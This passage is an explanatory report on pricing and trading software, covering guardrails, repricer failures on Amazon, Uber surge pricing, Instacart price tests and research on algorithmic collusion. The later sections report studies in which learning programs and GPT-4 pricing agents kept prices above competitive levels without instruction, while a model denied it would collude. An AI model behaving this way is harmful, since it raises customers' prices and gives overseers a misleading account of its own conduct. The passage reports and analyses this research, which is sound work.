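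It is harder to say which person is responsible. If a program sends a million bad orders, the cause could be a developer's mistake, a careless approval, a loose limit or a monitor who ignored an alert. The regulation requires clear lines of accountability, and it makes firms record who changed and approved each program, which helps investigators trace what happened. But the duties fall on the firm, and the Knight and Citigroup penalties described earlier were fines on the companies.

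UK rules put more pressure on individuals. Regulators approve the people who hold certain senior posts, and can take action against any of them who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. After its 2025 review, the FCA also used attestations with two firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). In an attestation, a firm formally confirms that it is meeting a requirement or will do so.

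The FMSB recommends two named owners for each AI trading strategy, one for the code and one for its use in the business. The AFM goes further and proposes that any AI agent able to send or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company that answers for it. Any agents it created would have the same regulatory status as the original. This would prevent a firm from claiming that nobody owned the program that sent an order, but if the sponsor is a company, the proposal still wouldn't identify a responsible person.

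Naming an owner is also fair only if that person can affect what the program does. The FMSB says that owners need suitable measurements, alerts and the means to intervene. The FCA found some firms that hadn't clearly defined who owned the pre-trade controls, and some whose lists of algorithms didn't say who was allowed to operate them. At such a firm, employees may lose time during an accident working out who has the authority to stop the program.

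## How does pricing software set prices, and how has it failed?

Pricing software usually collects data, estimates demand, computes a price, checks it against the shop's limits and publishes it. The resulting sales become data for the next round. Shops mostly choose these checks themselves, whereas trading firms must by law test every order against preset limits. In two well-known failures, no limit stopped prices that the sellers themselves didn't want. In two others, the software worked as designed, but customers objected to the result.

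### From data to a price

Food Trade News' *Algorithmic Pricing Offers Risk and Reward for Grocery Retail* describes software that takes in competitors' prices, the results of past promotions, estimates of how customers respond to price changes, and the weather. It recommends a price for each product, store and day. A repricer that only undercuts rivals doesn't need most of these inputs, because it doesn't estimate demand.

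Seth Moore, a former strategy chief at the online retailer Overstock.com, says in McKinsey's *The power—and pitfalls—of dynamic pricing for omnichannel retailers* that retailers' cost data are "almost always terrible", and that this becomes obvious only when software starts setting prices. An Overstock algorithm charged each product for the warehouse space of a full box, even if the box was half empty, which made bedsheets look much less profitable than they were.

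Suppose a shop buys a steel water bottle for $10 and sells 100 a day at $15. Let e stand for the sensitivity of demand to price, which economists call elasticity. If e is 3, raising the price by 1% cuts sales by about 3%. Provided that e is the same at every price, the most profitable price is:

price = cost × e ÷ (e − 1)

With a cost of $10 and an e of 3, that gives $10 × 3 ÷ 2 = $15. If the shop raises this price by 1%, it earns 15 cents more on each bottle it still sells, but it loses 3% of its sales. Each lost sale would have earned $5, so the loss comes to 15 cents for each bottle it used to sell. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the shop can't do better by changing the price slightly in either direction.

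If the estimate of e is wrong, the formula gives the wrong price. This table shows the price it gives for several estimates, and what the shop would earn at that price if the true value were still 3.

| Estimate of e | Price | Bottles sold a day | Profit a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $13.33 | 142 | $475 |
| 3 | $15 | 100 | $500 |
| 2 | $20 | 42 | $422 |
| 1.5 | $30 | 12.5 | $250 |
| 1.1 | $110 | 0.25 | $25 |

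Underestimating customers' price sensitivity costs the shop much more than overestimating it. An estimate that is too low by 1 loses $78 a day, compared with $25 for one that is too high by 1. With an estimate of 1.1, the software sets a price of $110 for a $15 bottle, and the shop sells one every four days. At exactly 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no price, and at 0.9 it gives a price of minus $90. A careful programmer would make the software reject any estimate near or below 1.

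An estimate of 1.1 could easily arise. Suppose the shop raises the price from $15 to $16.50 in December. Sales would normally fall from 100 a day to 75, but Christmas shoppers keep them at 90. Software that doesn't adjust for the season treats the whole change as an effect of the price and calculates e as about 1.1.

The shop can avoid this mistake by charging two prices during the same weeks, either in similar stores or to randomly chosen customers, since Christmas affects both groups alike. Moore thinks such testing is unavoidable and tells retailers to expect many of an algorithm's first recommendations to fail. He says most retailers should expect to reach good prices over weeks or months, because their data don't change fast enough to justify anything quicker.

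### What guardrails do with a bad price

For the water bottle, the shop might set a floor of $11, a ceiling of $20 and a 10% limit on daily changes. A price of $110 would break both the ceiling and the daily limit. The shop also has to decide what the software should do when a price breaks a limit.

The software could publish the nearest price that the guardrails allow. The bottle's price would then rise to $16.50 on the first day, $18.15 on the second and $19.97 on the third, and reach the $20 ceiling on the fourth. This would limit the damage but leave the estimate uncorrected. The software could instead keep the old price and alert an employee, which is usually safer. But if the supplier has just raised the cost to $16, the seller would lose a dollar on every bottle sold until the employee responds.

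Guardrails can also fail when they rely on the same wrong data as the formula. Suppose someone records the cost of the bottle as $1 instead of $10, and the shop has set its floor at 10% above cost. The formula gives a price of $1.50, and the floor is now $1.10, so the price passes. The limit on daily changes would block it, because it compares the new price with yesterday's price and doesn't use the cost. A shop is better protected if its guardrails use different data.

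Software can also go wrong when it publishes a price. Amazon has said that a new price can take up to 15 minutes to reach all its systems, and researchers who checked some product pages every minute saw old prices briefly reappear. Customers couldn't buy at the old prices, so this did little harm. A retailer whose website and tills showed different prices for longer would need to compare the prices customers see with those the software computed.

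### Where people come in

People decide what the software should aim for, set the guardrails and deal with the exceptions. The formula finds the most profitable price, but a shop that wants to clear its shelves before a new model arrives may prefer to sell the bottle at $12. Moore advises retailers to ask their finance chief early whether unsold stock or shrinking margins worry the company more. The retailer can then start with tests that move prices in the direction the finance chief favours, so that nobody panics and stops the project.

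Staff who buy and price goods can also contribute rules. One such employee at Overstock had built her own pricing method in a spreadsheet, and the company turned it into the algorithm for her whole category. She had a good basis for judging the software's prices because she already knew the reasoning behind them.

If a shop computes a million new prices and 0.1% of them break a guardrail, its staff have 1,000 exceptions to review. At two minutes each, that takes about 33 hours, or a day's work for four people. If 2% break a guardrail, the shop needs more than 80 people to review them in a day, and it will probably loosen the guardrails or approve exceptions without reading them, as can happen with a trading firm's limits.

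Moore wants retailers to get comfortable "taking hands off the wheel" as testing improves. Food Trade News is more cautious, and reports a private worry among grocers that their staff now merely react to the software's recommendations each morning. It argues that software can flag opportunities but lacks a good grocer's knowledge of the neighbourhood. Both views allow software to set most prices, but they differ on how often a person should overrule it. Neither source gives figures on whether software or people set better prices.

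### How sellers on Amazon used repricers

The most detailed public measurement of repricers in use is now more than ten years old. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, collected prices for 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes for about three months in 2014 and six weeks in 2015. They couldn't see which sellers used software, so they looked for sellers whose prices closely followed the lowest price, the second-lowest price or Amazon's own. To reduce the risk of coincidental matches, they counted a seller only if it had changed a product's price at least 20 times.

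The researchers found 543 such sellers, 2.4% of the total but 38% of those that had changed a price at least 20 times. With a minimum of ten changes instead of 20, they would have counted 918. The count leaves out sellers whose software sets prices from demand or stock without following a rival's prices.

Sellers had a strong reason to follow rivals' prices closely. When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon chooses one as the default, called the Buy Box, and 82% of sales went through it. Price was the best predictor of which seller Amazon would choose, though customer ratings also counted. Sellers with repricing software won the Buy Box more often than others at the same position in Amazon's ranking, except at the very top. They often won it without having the lowest price.

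Half of the products had more than 14 changes to the Buy Box price in six weeks, or about one every three days, and some had hundreds. Only 2% of products with a detected repricer kept the same price throughout, compared with 20% of the others. Chen and colleagues can't tell how much of this movement the repricers caused, because sellers may be more likely to use them where prices already change often. More recent grocery measurements, from 2025, test whether shoppers see different prices at the same moment and whether shops raise prices suddenly.

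### The $23.7 million book

In April 2011, two copies of a biology book reached prices in the millions of dollars because two sellers' programs each based their price on the other's. The biologist Michael Eisen described the case in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). A researcher in his laboratory wanted *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each offered a new copy, and the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91 plus $3.99 for shipping.

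Eisen watched the prices and worked out the pattern, which Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* quotes. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

That is an increase of nearly 27% a day, which doubles the price about every three days. Each round multiplies the price by 1.2684, so a book that began at $100 would cost about $127 after one round, $1,078 after ten and $23.4 million after 52. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, only ten rounds after the prices Eisen first saw. Then profnath noticed and lowered its price, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic pricing on Amazon* (2011).

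If the product of the two sellers' multipliers is above 1, prices keep rising unless something outside the loop stops them. Because profnath undercut by only 0.17%, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% would have made prices rise. A smaller markup still above that level would have slowed the rise, but the price would eventually have reached the millions. If the product is below 1, as when both sellers undercut each other, the price shrinks towards zero.

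Both rules made sense separately. Undercutting by a tiny amount wins customers at almost no cost. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* reports Eisen's explanation for the other rule, that bordeebook probably didn't own the book. If someone ordered it, bordeebook would have to buy a copy elsewhere, so it charged enough to cover that purchase and leave a profit.

A price ceiling set by either seller would have stopped the loop early. With a starting price of $100 and a ceiling of $200, the loop would have stopped in the third round. The ceiling had to be a fixed sum or be based on something other than the rival's price. If Eisen's guess is right, bordeebook's cost was whatever profnath charged, so a limit such as "no more than 30% above cost" would have been useless because it would have risen with profnath's price. The used copies at $35.54 would have been a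 better basis for a ceiling.

The mistake probably cost little, since few people will pay millions for a textbook. Programs that respond to each other can do more harm when they raise prices to levels that customers will still pay.

### An hour of penny prices

Sellers lose more from prices that are far too low than from prices that are far too high, because customers buy at the low ones. On Friday 12 December 2014, between about 7 and 8 p.m., a fault in the repricing tool RepricerExpress cut the prices of many independent sellers' goods on Amazon's UK site to as little as a penny. The company had promised that its tool would keep prices competitive "without constant attention", according to The Independent's *Amazon 1p glitch*. Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company* reported that one seller was holding its Christmas party when the fault struck.

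The company took about an hour to stop sending wrong prices and several more to restore the old ones. It told sellers at 9:33 p.m. that it was still looking for the cause, and at 11:08 p.m. that it was restoring their original prices. It finished most of this early on Saturday. As at Knight Capital, stopping the faulty output didn't undo what the software had already sent, so a penny price stayed on the site until somebody replaced it.

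Amazon cancelled most of the orders but couldn't cancel those it had already shipped. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reported that the video games seller Go2Games had shipped goods worth £10,990.78, for which customers had paid £146.59. Another seller said it had lost £100,000 of stock within two hours. Business Insider gave totals of up to 75 million items and more than 2,000 sellers, but neither the software company nor Amazon appears to have confirmed them.

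Sellers who paid Amazon to store and ship their goods were hit hardest, because its warehouses send orders out quickly. Those who packed their own parcels had time to notice errors such as a games console sold for a penny, so the delay before shipping served as an unplanned human review. Share trades allow much less time for such review, because the buyer can resell the shares within moments.

Two days later, RepricerExpress still hadn't explained the cause. A marketing director at Feedvisor, a rival company, told EcommerceBytes that such faults can happen when software lacks "sanity checks" before it sends prices to Amazon (*Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*). He had a product to sell, but his point is sound, because a rule that no price may fall below half of yesterday's would have blocked almost every penny price.

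If the same program computes the price and enforces the floor, one fault can disable both, so it is safer for Amazon to enforce a second floor. Amazon already had rules to catch pricing errors, but it let sellers opt out of all of them at once. The week before the fault, it had told UK sellers that the opt-out would end on 14 January 2015. From then on, they would have to set a minimum and maximum price for each product, or Amazon would apply default rules and take down any listing whose price looked like a mistake.

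A seller's price limits on Amazon can differ from those in their repricer. In a post on Amazon's seller forum, *Potential Low Pricing Error*, a seller described products that Amazon had suddenly flagged and whose minimum prices differed between the two systems. For example, a seller whose costs have fallen may lower the minimum in the repricer from £12 to £9 but forget to change it on Amazon. Amazon then flags a reasonable price of £10 as an error, which is a nuisance but costs the seller much less than a night of selling products for a penny.

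### When the price is the one the software was meant to set

Pricing software has listed a textbook for $23.7 million and a games console for a penny. A malfunction like this is fairly easy to define, because the seller would have rejected the price on seeing it. The seller also has a strong reason to fix the problem, because it loses sales or money.

Software can also work as designed and still set a price that customers object to. A check for errors won't find the problem. The company may even earn more while it lasts, so complaints usually come from outside. To catch it in advance, someone at the company has to ask how customers would react if they knew how the software set the price.

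Uber's software raises fares automatically when people request more rides than the available drivers can provide, which the company calls surge pricing. On the morning of 15 December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney, and people nearby tried to leave. Fares rose to four times the normal rate, according to NDTV's *Uber in Damage Control Mode After Hiking Prices Amid Sydney Siege* (2014).

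The software raised fares in response to a shortage of cars, as Uber had intended. It measured only requests and drivers, so it could not distinguish people fleeing a gunman from a crowd leaving a concert. Uber's staff knew the difference, but at first they defended the higher fares as a way to bring more drivers to the area. Within an hour of doing so, Uber had apologised and offered free rides and refunds, according to The Conversation's *How does Uber's surge pricing work and how ethical is it*. NDTV (2014) reported that Uber later admitted it had been wrong not to stop surge pricing immediately.

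Uber already had a suitable limit in the US. Its prices had doubled during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and in July 2014 it agreed with New York's attorney general to cap them in emergencies. Fox Business' *NY attorney general reaches deal with car service Uber* explains that the cap kept prices within the range of the previous 60 days, excluding the three highest. If the four highest prices in that period were 4, 3.5, 3 and 2.5 times the normal fare, the cap would be 2.5 times. Uber extended the policy nationwide but didn't apply it in Sydney.

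Even the American cap depended on somebody deciding that an emergency had begun. A safeguard that doesn't need this decision could pause any sudden rise to more than, say, twice the normal fare until an employee had checked the news. It would also delay some ordinary surges, such as those after a football match, so a few passengers would wait longer for a car.

Uber's defence of surge pricing assumes that higher fares attract drivers. Chen and Wilson studied its algorithm in *Observing Algorithmic Marketplaces In-the-Wild* and concluded that the incentive might not effectively change what drivers do. In an emergency, Uber can also pay drivers without charging passengers, as it did for the free rides in Sydney.

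Uber handled later emergencies better. It capped fares during a New York blizzard in January 2015, although the existing agreement required this (Primack, 2015, *Uber caps surge pricing during blizzard, but people still complain*). After an explosion in New York in September 2016, Uber posted a response very soon after the first news and appeared to be refunding surge fares (Fortune, 2016). That suggests staff had learned to step in sooner, though the cap already applied in New York.

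### Instacart's price tests

In September 2025, volunteers found that Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, was offering people different prices for the same goods from the same store at the same time. In *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), the think tank Groundwork Collaborative describes five tests it ran with the magazine publisher Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union. Volunteers joined a video call or met in a conference room, added the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets and took screenshots of the prices. They chose store pickup so that delivery costs couldn't explain any difference.

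About 74% of the items had more than one price. Among those, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Safeway supermarket in Washington, D.C., had five prices between $3.99 and $4.79. The price of a whole basket varied by about 7%.

The researchers could use data from only 193 of the 437 participants, mostly because the others' screenshots were incomplete or showed the wrong product or store. The volunteers also weren't representative of US shoppers. These problems make the results a weaker guide to how many Instacart customers saw the higher prices, but they cast little doubt on the main finding, because a single pair of valid screenshots is enough to prove that two people saw different prices.

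The estimate that the differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year is much less certain. It is 7% of the roughly $17,400 that Instacart says such a family spends on groceries, and 7% is about the gap between the highest and lowest totals in the baskets that Groundwork Collaborative lists. A family would lose $1,200 only if it always got high prices instead of low ones. If Instacart assigned prices again each time, the family would sometimes pay more and sometimes less. The tests lasted about an hour each, so they can't show how long anyone kept the same prices.

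The researchers checked whether Instacart had used personal data to set the prices, which was the most alarming possibility. They found no meaningful link between prices and shoppers' age, income, gender or race, or, in the tests where they compared it, how often shoppers used Instacart. This fits Instacart's explanation that it assigned customers to the tests at random, though a sample of 193 could miss a small effect.

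Random tests are also the cleanest way to estimate e. Suppose 1,000 shoppers see eggs at $3.99 and 200 of them buy, while another 1,000 see the same eggs at $4.79 and 116 buy. The 20% higher price cut sales by 42%, which corresponds to an e of about 3. Both groups shopped on the same day, so Christmas and the weather can't distort the result. In 2022, Instacart bought Eversight, which made its testing software. Instacart told retailers that the software could raise their sales by 1% to 3%, and that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment".

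The software therefore worked as intended. Setting prices at random makes these tests accurate but also unpopular, because two neighbours who compare receipts find that one paid more purely by chance. Moore had advised retailers to keep base prices the same for everyone and vary only discounts, because customers resent learning that someone else got a better price. A price guardrail wouldn't have helped, since $4.79 is a plausible price for eggs. The useful check was to decide before the tests began whether customers would accept them.

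On 22 December 2025, Instacart ended all tests of item prices on its platform. It said that families who shop for the same items from the same store at the same time now see the same prices. The company denied that the tests had been dynamic or surveillance pricing, and said they had never used personal data or responded to supply and demand. Retailers may still charge different prices at different stores, and can test prices that way. But stores differ in their customers and local rivals, so a reliable result takes more stores or more time.

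Instacart still lets retailers and food brands test discounts on different customers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. The volunteers had also found that everyone at one Safeway saw ketchup at $4.99, but the "original" price beside it ranged from $5.29 to $5.59, which made the same price look like a better bargain to some people than to others. A supervisor who checked only what customers paid would have found no difference.

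### Do shops use electronic labels for sudden increases?

Supermarkets with paper labels can't easily change prices during the day, because an employee has to replace each label by hand. Electronic shelf labels remove that obstacle. Some US lawmakers and shoppers fear that supermarkets will use them for surge pricing, such as charging more for ice cream on a hot afternoon.

The main study of surge pricing with electronic shelf labels found "virtually no surge pricing" before or after a grocery chain installed them, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. UC San Diego's *New research debunks fears of supermarket surge pricing with electronic shelf labels* (2025) reports that Ioannis Stamatopoulos, Robert Sanders and Robert Bray, who work at three US universities, examined more than 180 million observations of product prices. Jacobs reported in *New study finds little evidence of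 surge pricing* that the data covered five years and that the chain adopted the labels in 2022.

In McCombs School of Business' *Digital Shelf Labels*, Stamatopoulos gives two reasons. Grocers compete hard on price, so a sudden increase could send customers to a rival. It is also hard to measure how shoppers respond to a brief event. A shop that wanted to raise ice cream prices for one hot afternoon would need to know e for that afternoon, and a few hours of sales in one store don't provide enough data for a good estimate.

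The comparison over time is a good design because it can separate the effect of the labels from the chain's earlier habits. With so many observations, even fairly rare surges should have been visible. But the study covers only one chain, so its title, "Electronic shelf labels have not led to surge pricing in US grocery retail" (as given in Coupons in the News' *Nothing to fear here*, 2025), is broader than its data can support. Another chain might behave differently, and this one could change its policy as its software improves.

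The study also doesn't cover the kind of pricing that volunteers found on Instacart. None of the five stores in those tests had electronic labels. A shelf label shows everyone the same price at any given moment, whereas a phone app can charge two neighbours different amounts. A supermarket with electronic labels does have to make sure that a price doesn't rise between a shopper picking up an item and paying for it, which it could do by raising prices only when the store is closed.

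## Can pricing software raise prices across a market without anyone deciding it?

In simulations, pricing programs have learned to keep prices high without anyone telling them to, and evidence from German petrol stations suggests that this may have happened in a real market. Economists call it collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level by punishing anyone who undercuts them. When people collude, investigators can look for an agreement, but programs may keep prices high without ever making one.

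Checks on single prices can't detect this. Suppose two shops sell similar steel water bottles that cost them $10 each, and competition would keep the price at about $15. Both shops now charge $18. That is below the $20 ceiling in the earlier example, and neither shop ever raised its price by more than 10% in a day. An employee who compares the shops will find that their prices match. To notice the problem, the employee would have to know what the shops would charge if they were competing, which isn't in any record.

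### How a program learns from trial and error

Many of the experiments use Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of scores. With two sellers and 15 possible prices, each row stands for one combination of the prices that the sellers charged last time, and each column for a price that the program could charge now. That makes 225 rows and 3,375 scores. Each score estimates the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. In every period, the program does the following:

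1. It finds the row for the two latest prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest score in that row, but sometimes picks one at random to see how well it does.
3. It records its profit and the rival's price. The two prices just charged determine the next row.
4. It updates the one score it has just tested.

The update is a weighted average:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next row)

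Here α is the weight on the latest result, and δ is how much the next period's profit counts compared with profit now. With an α of 0.15, a δ of 0.95, an old score of 190, a profit of $10 and a best score of 200 in the next row, the new score is 191.5.

Because the formula includes the next row's best score, the program can learn that a price cut doesn't pay. Suppose a high price earns $10 and leads to a row whose best score is 200. Its score is then 10 + 0.95 × 200 = 200. Undercutting the rival earns $14 immediately, but if the rival then cuts its own price, the best score in the next row might be only 190. The price cut then scores 14 + 0.95 × 190 = 194.5. After enough trials, the price cut has the lower score and the program stops choosing it, even though no programmer wrote a rule about price wars.

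### Programs that punished price cuts

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let such programs compete in a simulated market. Two sellers with equal costs offered similar but not identical products and set their prices at the same time. The programs started with no information about the market and could not communicate. If each product cost the seller $10, the competitive price would be about $14.70. At that price, neither seller could earn more that period by changing only its own price. A single owner of both products would charge about $19.20.

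The researchers measured profits on a scale from the competitive level (0%) to the monopoly level (100%). The average was between 70% and 90% across all the learning settings they tried, and 85% in the experiment they examined most closely. In this market, a monopoly earns roughly 50% more than two competing sellers combined. If each seller would earn $100 under competition, it would earn about $142 at the 85% level.

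High prices alone don't prove collusion, since programs that have learned badly may also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until the programs' behavior had stabilized, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other then cut its price too. If both had been charging $17.80, for example, the second program dropped to about $15.40, whatever the size of the first cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut its price first made less profit than if it had kept its price unchanged.

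The researchers also had the programs give less weight to future profits, which makes punishment less of a deterrent. The profit gain fell to as little as 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from rounding, because the programs could choose from only 15 prices. The drop is strong evidence that the punishments were keeping prices high.

Adding sellers weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. It also fell below 60% when one seller entered and left the market at random, and in many of those cases cutting the price was profitable.

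### Would anyone wait that long?

The main objection is that these programs learn slowly. At a typical setting, they needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. A shop that changed its price every 15 minutes would need about 24 years, and it would lose money on random prices for much of that time. Competitors could also exploit a program while it learned.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits began to rise long before the programs had settled, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. They tested how well this training carried over by pairing each program with a new opponent. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The gain recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, though not quite to the old level. A tenth of 24 years is still more than two years, so the objection holds for a shop that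 uses this kind of program, but it is much weaker in financial markets, where programs could complete millions of rounds in days or hours.

The results also depend on the set-up. Both sellers used the same kind of program, and demand and costs were simpler than in any real market. The researchers didn't test, for instance, what happens when one seller's costs fall. That seller may lower its price without meaning to undercut its rival, and a program that punishes the cut could start a pointless price war.

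### Language models need no training

A shop can use a commercial language model to set prices from the first day. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 models in the same simulated market for 300 periods. Each model received the prices of up to 100 previous periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't suggest colluding or mention that the rival was also a computer.

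The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated that the model should do nothing to undermine profitability. The other encouraged riskier experiments and pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopoly's. A manager or lawyer who reviewed the first version would probably see nothing wrong with it, since every business wants to protect its profits.

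Fish and colleagues examined the models' notes to find out why the models kept prices high. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. They then went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the model set the next price again. On a product that costs $10, this raised the price by about 39 cents on average, while sentences about undercutting the rival lowered it by about 38 cents. The notes therefore affected the prices, although part of the change may have come from deleting the model's other notes.

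There is less evidence that the models punished each other for price cuts. When one model's price was $1 lower, the other's was about 10 cents lower in the next period under the first version of the instructions, and only about 2 cents lower under the second. With responses that mild, a rival could easily profit from cutting its price. Fish and colleagues use "collusion" more broadly than Calvano's team, for any high prices that learning programs reach without people designing them to. The evidence of collusion in that sense is clear, but the high prices may result more from cautious pricing than from a real threat of retaliation.

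GPT-4 is an old model, so the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026 and found similar results. The results also held when demand varied at random and when the two sellers used different pricing programs. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a related experiment from 2024, in which language models ran firms that chose how much of several products to make. The models divided the products between them, so each faced less competition, again without exchanging messages.

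These are still simulations with very few sellers. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, but that doesn't show that the tools set fares on their own or that fares rose as a result.

A seller can't rule out the problem by asking the model. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered no and explained that price-fixing is illegal. Several honest sellers could get the same answer and still end up with prices that hurt their customers. Daniel Glad, a senior US antitrust prosecutor, said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", and that a company has no serious antitrust programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

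### Trading programs that hold back

Trading firms can also earn more by competing less. Suppose a share trades at €10, and two firms learn that it is worth €10.60. Every 1,000 shares they buy pushes the price up by 20 cents. If each firm buys 1,000 shares, the price rises to €10.40 and each earns €200. If each buys only 750, the price rises to €10.30 and each earns €225. But a firm that buys 1,000 while the other buys 750 earns €250, so each has a reason to buy more.

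In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which Q-learning programs traded. The programs learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have by competing. This happened in one of two ways, depending on how much the price revealed about the other programs' trades.

When there was little random trading, an unusually large price move after good news meant that somebody had probably bought heavily. The programs learned to trade cautiously after small moves and heavily after large ones. Heavy trading cut everyone's profits, so it worked as a punishment, much like the price wars in Calvano's market.

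When random trading hid what the others were doing, the programs still traded cautiously, but this time because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose cautious trading always earns €8, while heavy trading is equally likely to earn €30 or nothing, an average of €15. A program that earns nothing on its first few heavy trades gives heavy trading a low score and stops doing it, so it never gets the results that would correct the score. If it overrates heavy trading instead, it keeps trading heavily and later results correct the score, so mistakes that favour caution last longer. Dou and colleagues call this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and the first one "artificial intelligence".

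A trading firm's supervisors would not easily notice either mechanism. An order for 750 shares passes every pre-trade control that an order for 1,000 would pass. The program doesn't mislead anyone about supply or demand, so software that looks for spoofing wouldn't flag it. Other investors lose because they trade with better-informed firms at prices that reflect less of what those firms know.

Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, yet the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is fair for the second mechanism, in which the programs simply learn badly. It also matters legally, because US competition enforcement focuses on communication and evidence of shared intent. But other investors are no better off if the behavior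 is called something else. More seriously, the study is a working paper about a simulated market and doesn't show that real trading firms' programs behave this way.

### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017 and a public authority collects every station's prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) compared stations' margins before and after the stations seemed to start using such software. The margin is the gap between the retail price before VAT and the wholesale price.

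The researchers couldn't see which stations used pricing software, so they looked for sudden changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as a user if at least two of these changed abruptly within eight weeks. About 30% of stations met the test, most of them in mid-2017.

A station that buys software may differ from its neighbours in other ways that could raise its margins, such as having a better manager. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used the share of stations in the same brand that had adopted software. A brand's head office can encourage its stations to adopt the software regardless of how good any one local manager is. This table shows the estimated effects.

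| Local market | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up 2.2 cents a litre, or about 28% |

Across all stations, adopting the software raised margins by about 9%. Stations without competitors did not gain, though they should have if the software had only helped to predict demand or buy fuel at better times. This suggests that the software weakened competition. A driver filling a 50-litre tank would have paid about €1.10 more before tax, and probably wouldn't have noticed.

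Margins in the two-station markets started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. The researchers take this as a sign that the programs gradually learned to avoid competing, since programs that priced badly should have raised margins at once. That is plausible, but managers may also have needed a year to learn how to use the software, and the price data fit both explanations.

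The size of the effect is also uncertain. When the researchers used local broadband quality instead of the brand's decisions to predict adoption, their estimates were about five times as large. Some stations may also have changed their pricing for reasons unrelated to software. The percentages here come from a 2020 draft, and Assad and colleagues' final version, published in 2024, still relies on inferred adoption dates. The researchers knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any fuel brand or software company. The finding that margins rose only when both stations adopted the software is more informative than any single percentage, because it is hard to explain without some effect on competition.

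### When one shop's software is faster

Software can also raise prices without collusion. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked the prices of allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

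The example of the two shops, which pay $10 for each water bottle, shows how a difference in speed can raise both sellers' prices. When both charge $15, each sells 100 bottles a day and makes a $500 profit. A shop loses 20 sales a day for every dollar it adds to its own price and gains 16 for every dollar its rival adds.

If one shop raised its price to $16 and the other stayed at $15, the first would sell 80 bottles and earn only $480, so neither shop raises its price. Now suppose one shop can change its price only on Sundays, while the other has software that always responds with the price most profitable for its own shop. When the slow shop charges $16, the software charges $15.40. The slow shop then sells about 86 bottles and earns $518, and the fast shop sells 108 and earns $583.

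Both shops earn more and their customers pay more, although neither shop has punished the other or agreed to anything. The slow shop gains little from a low price because the fast shop can respond immediately. The faster seller charges less, as in Brown and MacKay's data. Someone checking the fast shop's software would find a program that undercuts its rival, which most people would expect to see in a competitive market.

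Brown and MacKay estimate that the retailers' pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, compared with a market in which all five set prices at the same time. The estimates come from a model fitted to the data, because nobody can observe the same market without the software. The 10% and 30% price gaps were observed directly, but speed may not fully explain them, since retailers differ in other ways and some customers may pay extra for a shop they know. In Brown and MacKay's theory, an ordinary repricer with a fixed rule is enough to raise prices, whereas Calvano's requires programs that learn.

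### RealPage and the right to refuse

In the US, the main legal fight over shared pricing software has been about rents. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords daily. In 2024, the Justice Department and several states sued the company, alleging that it collected confidential data from competing landlords and used it to recommend rents to all of them.

Suppose a landlord has ten empty flats listed at $1,500 a month. The landlord doesn't know what its competitors' tenants pay after discounts, so it may cut the rent to $1,450 to be safe. If pricing software has access to the competitors' leases and finds that similar flats rent for $1,550, it can recommend an increase instead. The competitors receive recommendations based partly on this landlord's data, so they too have less reason to offer discounts. Each recommended rent looks reasonable because it is close to what others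 charge.

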